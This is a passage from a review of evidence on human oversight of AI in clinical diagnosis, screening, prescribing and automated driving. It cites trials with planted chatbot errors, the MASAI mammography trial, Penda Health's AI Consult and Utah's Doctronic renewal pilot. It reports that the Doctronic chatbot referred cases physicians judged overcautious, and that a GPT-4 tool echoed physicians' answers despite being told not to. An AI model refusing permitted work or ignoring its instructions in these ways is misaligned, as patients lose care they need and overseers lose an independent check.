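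Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the errors. These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by about 28 points in the vignettes where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

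As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group worked without AI, so it is also unknown whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

A clinician who repeats the software's mistake might have made it anyway, because some cases mislead both people and software. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could check for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses on screen. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor saw none of its output.

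When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same error in 57% of consultations. Doctors who couldn't see it made the same error in 40%. The 17-point gap could be due to chance, but even if it is real, most of the shared errors came from the difficulty of the case. Studies that count every agreement with a wrong suggestion as automation bias will therefore exaggerate it. Wrong advice from people may be just as harmful. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians' accuracy fell about as much whether the researchers attributed the same bad advice to an AI or to a human expert.

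### When the whole system fails

Software can also malfunction and start making frequent errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether clinicians would notice. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. They also saw a visual trace of each sound and the AI's classification. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in testing.

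The researchers had set the AI's answers by hand. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each sound in the final block with the trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the AI got nine of ten answers right, so participants did worse than it would have done alone. On average, they must have changed at least 9% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In the last block, all of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants caught 58% of them, compared with the 50% a coin toss would have caught.

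Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer, which showed how accurate they were without it. This accuracy did not change significantly from block to block, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block onwards, people using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than people without it. In every block, therefore, either the AI alone or unaided people were more accurate than people reviewing the AI's answers.

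Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned it unprompted, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own unaided judgements fell sooner, even though those judgements were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

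Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience made no measurable difference, but one could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The AI's performance also collapsed unusually abruptly. Hospital software might fail more gradually or intermittently, which could be harder to spot, though staff would have months to notice rather than 40 recordings. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the fall in participants' accuracy. The mismatched traces are a less likely explanation, because participants who answered before seeing the AI's opinion saw the same traces and their unaided accuracy held up.

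A physician sees patients one at a time and may never see enough of the software's errors to recognise a pattern. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share the responsibility, since they can monitor results across many patients. This would add over-the-loop control to the physician's in-the-loop oversight.

### Forming an opinion first

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. This popular remedy for automation bias should make them examine the evidence themselves and notice when the software disagrees. But in the final block, participants who answered first ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer before listening. Many of those who answered first must have given up a correct answer.

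In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. The trial involved 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the physician's. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's analysis. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on a set of vignettes. Those who gave their own analysis first scored 75% using ordinary reference sources, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points.

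Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would most affect a patient. Among those who answered first, consulting the AI raised the score for these decisions in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

Physicians who were asked first pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI unexpectedly tended to repeat them, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to disregard what the physician had written. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Some of the overlap may have another cause, but the second opinion was clearly less independent than it looked. A hospital could avoid this by having the software analyse the case before it receives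 the physician's view, and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

Neither trial supports opinion-first review as a way of catching more errors. It may still be worth using because it records how well clinicians do unaided, which a hospital needs to know. Schlicker and colleagues think it might also help preserve clinicians' skills, although they did not test this.

### Showing the reasoning

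Clinicians might find the flaw in an AI's answer if they could see how the AI reached it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

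Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the AI.

Their figures on wrong advice give only partial support to that conclusion:

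| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 63% to 80% |

(The ranges cover cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was also wrong.) Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. Their advantage came partly from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. They were also somewhat more willing to accept its correct diagnoses. The reasoning format still did better after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning made no significant difference.

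The clearer result is that a list of alternatives can do harm. Doctors often draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon, but seeing five named options may make them think the answer must be one of the five. Even this result should be read cautiously, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones. These figures also don't show how often radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis found the right one.

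### Confidence signals

In RSNA's 2023 announcement, Dratsch suggested that showing how confident the software is might reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 72 physicians who had AI training. Each physician diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

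Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating for the particular recommendation, shown with a green, amber or red light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw both signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

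This is the most promising of the remedies tested against planted errors. Because each participant received both signals or neither, the trial can't show which one helped. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, since physicians can use it to decide which cases to check more closely. Participants in the heart-sound experiment also knew the AI's test accuracy, and it did not protect them.

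The light depends on the other three models to catch ChatGPT's mistakes. They may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, because nothing in the case itself led ChatGPT to make it. But a misleading detail in the case that fools ChatGPT could fool them too, and the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. Testing the signals on ChatGPT's own errors would show how serious this problem is. The interval is also wide enough to include a benefit too small to justify the extra software.

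### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and turn down advice that would have corrected them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was the first prominent sign of this. The study gave 50 US physicians up to six vignettes each. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the reference sources. Access to GPT-4 made little difference to how well the physicians did, but GPT-4 did far better than either group when the researchers gave it the same vignettes.

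| Trial | Model | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, customised | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Kidney disease trial (below) | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

Goh and colleagues did not measure why the physicians gained so little. The physicians may have rejected good suggestions. They may also have asked poor questions, because they had to write their own instructions for GPT-4, while the researchers had refined theirs. Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring with a system that guided the conversation, and their physicians gained seven to ten points. The system's design probably helped, but these physicians were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used a chatbot of this kind, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

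Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, directly measured clinicians' rejection of AI suggestions. They gave 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, difficult cases and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. Clinicians in the AI group answered, then read a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. The suggestion was fixed, so they didn't need to know how to question a chatbot.

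In 178 answers, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. After seeing the correct diagnosis on the screen, clinicians corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong, a false override rate of 52% for this group. Bentegeac and colleagues relate this to interviews in which physicians described filtering AI output through their own reasoning. Reviewers should do this, but a suggestion that contradicts a physician's reasoning can look equally implausible whether it is right or wrong.

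In this trial, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the clinician saw an incorrect suggestion. This is hard to compare with the heart-sound result, which looks much worse. The 69 probably include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, which bad advice could not have spoiled. Clinicians could also list three diagnoses, so they could add GPT-5's wrong suggestion without removing their own right one. With heart sounds, following the AI's wrong answer meant abandoning the correct one.

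Telling clinicians to be more sceptical would therefore help in some settings and hurt in others. More scepticism would have protected the participants listening to heart sounds, but it would have led the kidney specialists to reject even more good advice.

Some physicians and investors conclude that human reviewers will soon be less reliable than the AI they check. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone, and research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that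 it is more accurate. They say this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. One of the co-authors runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

The kidney trial fits their argument well, since clinicians who simply copied GPT-5 would have beaten those who used their judgement. Other results fit it less well. In trials by Everett and colleagues and by Cusacovich and colleagues, the difference between doctors using AI and the AI alone could have been due to chance, so neither trial shows that the doctors helped or did harm. The models in all these trials are older than those now available. With a stronger model, clinicians would lose more accuracy by rejecting correct advice.

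Advice may also help more on some cases than on others. With the assistant, the Spanish doctors included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. Accuracy rose by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 points on the easiest quarter. These differences may not justify showing the advice only for hard cases, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined the easiest cases as those on which unassisted doctors had done best in the same experiment. Some of those doctors will have been lucky, which makes the assistant look worse on easy cases and better on hard ones than it really is.

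### What vignettes leave out

A vignette gives the clinician and the AI the same information, selected and summarised by someone who knows the diagnosis. In a clinic, the physician must decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. The patient may mention something that is not in the record, or look much sicker than their measurements suggest. Access to such information is one of the best reasons to have a human reviewer, and most of these experiments leave it out. They therefore probably underestimate what a physician can add. They may also overestimate the AI's accuracy, because language models learn from text that includes many tidy case descriptions.

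Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, which found that the models outperformed people in 33% of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians were more experienced.

Vignettes may make reviewers look better than they are. Participants know they are being assessed, and nobody interrupts them. Planted errors are also frequent, which makes them easier to catch. They made up 30% of suggestions in the mammography experiment and half of what participants saw in both trials with planted chatbot errors. But physicians might check more carefully when a patient's life is at risk than in an experiment, where a mistake harms nobody. It is hard to know which of these effects is larger, so we can't tell from these studies whether catch rates in a hospital would be higher or lower.

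*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians could see a list of diagnoses from an AI. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the AI's top suggestion in 60.9%. These agreement rates alone don't show how often the clinicians were right.

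## Which forms of clinical review have worked in routine care?

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two. This almost halved the radiologists' reading work, with no sign that they missed more cancers. Evidence for other arrangements is weaker. Doctors in Britain often left an AI tool unused, and an AI that checked clinicians' work in Kenya improved their notes but had no clear effect on patients' health.

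### Software that decides how many radiologists read a scan

Radiologists interpret hundreds of mammograms a week, and most show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan independently, which is difficult when radiologists are scarce.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could take over some of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, screening followed the steps that AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* and other accounts of the trial describe:

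1. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10 for cancer risk.
2. Exams with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and exams with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.
4. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

This is a form of selective referral, but only the second reading depends on the score. A radiologist still reads every exam.

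The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The first row below comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
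| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, puts the reduction in reading work at 44%. Since one radiologist reads every exam, this arrangement could save at most about 50%.

An *interval cancer* is one found between a clear screening result and the next screening. Some are new and others were visible on the scan but overlooked, so their number is the closest thing to a count of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

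The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. With the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates work out to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so AusDoc's headline is too strong. The trial was designed to test a more modest claim, non-inferiority, and its results ruled out AI-supported screening being worse than standard double reading by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance.

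Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It rose mainly because AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. The next round of screening might have found many of the extra cancers anyway, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel believes the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

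Detection improved without many more false alarms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

MASAI can't show how much the radiologists contributed, because no group relied on AI alone. The radiologist who read a low-scoring exam may have caught many of the software's errors or hardly any. The trial also changed the number of readers and added marks to the images at the same time, so the effect of each is unknown. But it does give screening programmes good evidence on whether software can safely replace the second radiologist on most scans.

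That result is more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors would suggest, probably because the software in those experiments made unusually many errors and because the score directs extra human attention to the exams most likely to show cancer. The approach is weakest when the software gives a low score to an exam with cancer, since only one radiologist reads it and may search less carefully if the software has marked nothing. If radiologists missed cancers this way in MASAI, they did not miss enough to raise the overall rate of interval cancers.

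Another design avoids that weakness by having radiologists read each exam without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each exam this way. If the AI's score was above a set level, the exam went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading. It keeps all three assessments independent but saves no work on the first two readings.

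### A tool that doctors don't use

MASAI's software was built into the screening process, whereas doctors in a British trial called TRICORDER could choose whether to use the AI tool they were given. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, studied a stethoscope that uses AI to detect heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and heart valve disease. They randomly assigned general practices to receive the stethoscopes or continue as usual.

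The practices with AI stethoscopes did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall. The trial team's announcement, Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, attributes this mainly to many doctors not using the device consistently. Pillay's blog post about the trial, *The algorithm is not enough*, describes mundane barriers. The stethoscope did not connect to patients' electronic records, so doctors had to enter results by hand, and a clean signal was sometimes hard to get. Doctors thought fixing the connection would do more than money to encourage use.

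Low uptake can hide a large effect. If a device doubled diagnoses among patients examined with it, but doctors used it on only one in ten relevant patients, the practice would make about 10% more diagnoses overall, an increase small enough for a trial to easily miss.

Patients whom doctors examined with the AI stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the comparison group, according to Pillay. This figure is much less reliable than the overall result. Doctors are more likely to use the device when a patient is already breathless or has swollen ankles, and matching patients on their records can't fully remove that difference. The overall result is a fair comparison between whole practices, because chance alone decided which ones received the device. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, contrasts this result with earlier headlines, which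 came from a conference presentation.

A reviewer's catch rate in a laboratory applies to routine care only if the review takes place. A hospital that buys a tool to support its doctors should therefore measure how often they use it before measuring how accurate they are with it.

### Do clinicians lose their own skill?

Heavy use of AI brings a different risk. During a colonoscopy, a doctor, the endoscopist, uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how endoscopists in Poland performed without this help after they had become used to it. Zhou (2025) summarises their study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

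The study compared 795 colonoscopies from before the clinics adopted AI with 648 from afterwards, all performed without AI. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

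Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News* that every endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They said detection fell in several centres and among most of the endoscopists. They had expected a small effect at most.

The study is observational, so it can't prove that AI caused the drop. Colonoscopies were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and something else may have changed between them, such as the endoscopists' workload or the kind of patient who had a colonoscopy without AI. The result remained after researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon described the study as the first real-world evidence that might point to deskilling from AI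 in colonoscopy.

Later evidence conflicts with this. A prospective study of long-term AI use in colonoscopy found that endoscopists maintained their detection performance, with no evidence of deskilling. That study was also observational, and the paper recommends larger and longer ones. Whether AI use deskills endoscopists therefore remains an open question, and settling it would take a trial that regularly tests them without AI.

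If the Polish result is right, the endoscopists may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight adenomas and searched less actively when it was switched off, rather than forgotten how to recognise them. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. In either case, endoscopists would also be less likely to notice growths that the software fails to highlight.

### AI that checks the clinician

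Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses software to check clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult reviews them and offers advice, with a red alert for the most serious problems. The officer can accept, adapt or ignore the advice.

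One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart murmur "on any other day". She credited the tool with helping her, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Under this arrangement, the officer examines the patient and forms an opinion, so they keep practising the skill that a good decision depends on. The software needs to interrupt only when it detects a problem, although frequent alerts could lead staff to ignore them. But it can check only what the officer has typed, so it can't catch an error caused by a missed examination or question unless the gap shows in the notes.

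The first results came from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of about 40,000 visits in which clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda had fitted the tool to the way its staff worked and encouraged them to use it, and the study found that both were necessary.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

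Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The unadjusted failure rate was higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

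The tool did improve the officers' notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. This may reflect better care, or officers may have got used to writing whatever passes the software's checks. Antibiotic prescribing for fever did not change, though it might have been expected to.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and their findings help to explain why better advice had so little effect on patients:

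| | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Experts thought the officer's response unjustified | 71.6% |

The experts had doubts about only 82 pieces of advice in total, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice they considered sound. The kidney specialists who rejected GPT-5's correct diagnoses made a similar mistake. Some officers may have had good reasons that the notes did not record, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Following every alert would not be safe either, because about one in 24 contained unsafe or inappropriate advice.

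The trial may understate what such a tool can do. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement, and newer models are much better than GPT-4o. Two weeks is also a short time to see the benefit of a correct diagnosis. But treatment failure was so rare that even a large proportional improvement would help only a few patients in 1,000. Researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

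The case for the tool also rests on its low cost, about four US cents per patient, and on a reduction of about 15 cents in average spending on antibiotics. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it. A clinic could reasonably decide that such a cheap check is worth having for the occasional infant with a murmur, provided that the alerts don't mislead its staff.

### Withdrawing the physician in stages

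Utah is testing whether a chatbot run by the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions without a person approving each decision. The law normally reserves this task for licensed professionals, but a state programme can waive such rules for companies that want to test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a clinician has already prescribed.

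The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The chatbot looks up the prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can't prescribe controlled drugs or change a treatment plan, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the number of patients in the first two.

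| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Renewals, soon after the chatbot issues them |
| 3 | All later patients | A random sample |

The physician is in the loop at first and can prevent a bad renewal. In phase two, the physician moves over the loop and can no longer prevent one, but may find it in time to warn the patient. Accounts of phase two differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases.

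In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The chatbot referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

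Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians thought renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had not approved, so this method could only raise the agreement rate. Any wrong approvals among the 91% that the first physician had approved would have gone undetected.

The physicians worked with Doctronic and based their judgements on what the chatbot had gathered. They could notice if it drew the wrong conclusion from a patient's answer, but would find it harder to notice if it had failed to ask an important question. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the chatbot as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but two physicians who read the same incomplete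 record can make the same mistake. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could catch such mistakes if the evaluators contact patients or check their full medical records.

In a similar pilot by a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce will allow a move to random monthly samples only after physicians have agreed with more than 98% of the company's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet the 98% threshold.

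If the physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of thumb that Lijo uses for 95% confidence. After 1,250 renewals without an error, this upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error, and a dangerous drug interaction could be rarer than either.

The software may also change after the physicians have checked it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since so many referrals had been overcautious. This would help patients who need their medicine, but the system would also approve some cases that the earlier version referred as too doubtful. The error rate in these cases could be higher, so they need a new round of full review. The company also hopes to add to the 191 drugs that the chatbot can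 now renew, and renewals of the new drugs would need full review too.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. TechTarget quotes their argument that a renewal requires a physician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose safely and check that the drug still works. Doctronic, however, told the state in its proposal that physicians renew many prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the chatbot's questions could be a better check than a physician's signature. The pilot hasn't tested this because it has no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

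About three months after the January launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that no serious safety incident had come to the state's attention, but that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, so its results up to then are for a chatbot with a physician reviewing every renewal. By October, the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

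The state refused the board's request, saying the pilot met the normal standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. Once phase three begins, the state will need evidence that the chatbot meets that standard by itself.

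## Can a driver supervise a car that usually drives itself?

A driver who is paying attention can usually take over from a car in two or three seconds. But drivers often stop paying attention to a car that rarely goes wrong, and may look up too late. A driver also has to spot and correct an error while the car is moving, whereas the physicians who check Utah's prescription chatbot can set a doubtful renewal aside and return to it.

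### The steps of a takeover

A takeover begins when the driver notices a hazard on the road or a *takeover request*, which is a sound, light or vibration that signals the driver to take control. The driver then looks at the road, works out what is happening and decides whether to brake or steer. The driver also has to move their hands and feet back to the wheel and pedals. Researchers measure takeover time from the hazard or request until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

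*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 sets of results, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds. It averaged 2.14 seconds under partial automation (Level 2), where drivers had to watch the road, and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above, where they could do something else. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

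A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres each second. If the driver takes 2.14 seconds to touch the controls, the car travels 64 metres in that time. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64 metres, so the car stops nearly 130 metres beyond the point where the driver could first have reacted.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance at 30 m/s |
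|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | +40 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s | +36 m |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s | +9 m |
| Receiving a takeover request | −0.58 s | −17 m |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | −30 m |

The last row suggests that experiments overstate how well drivers take over. Someone who has just had to take over expects to do it again, and even first-time participants know that researchers are watching them. On a commute, a driver may not have had to take over for months. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. However, drivers reacted faster in urgent situations, so some of the longer times may come from people who saw no need to hurry.

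Average takeover times also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), presenting the findings in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some drivers took much longer than average to take over, and that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well, so a driver who took the wheel in one second but swerved into the next lane would still count as fast.

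Alerts help, but estimates of how much vary widely. The 0.58-second reduction in the table is about a fifth of the overall average, whereas *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a reduction of 64.7%. But a car can request a takeover only if its software detects a problem. At Level 2, the driver also has to catch the errors the software misses.

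### Why a better car can be harder to supervise

People are more likely to miss a failure when a system fails less often. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of this from air traffic control, aviation and shipping. It concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. People also get worse at detecting failures the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

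A better car may still be safer overall. Suppose a person driving unaided mishandles one hazard in 10,000, and a car driving itself mishandles one in 100. The driver must then catch more than 99% of the car's errors for supervised driving to be safer than ordinary driving. If the car mishandles only one hazard in 1,000, catching more than 90% is enough. (This leaves out false overrides, which in a car mostly mean unnecessary braking.)

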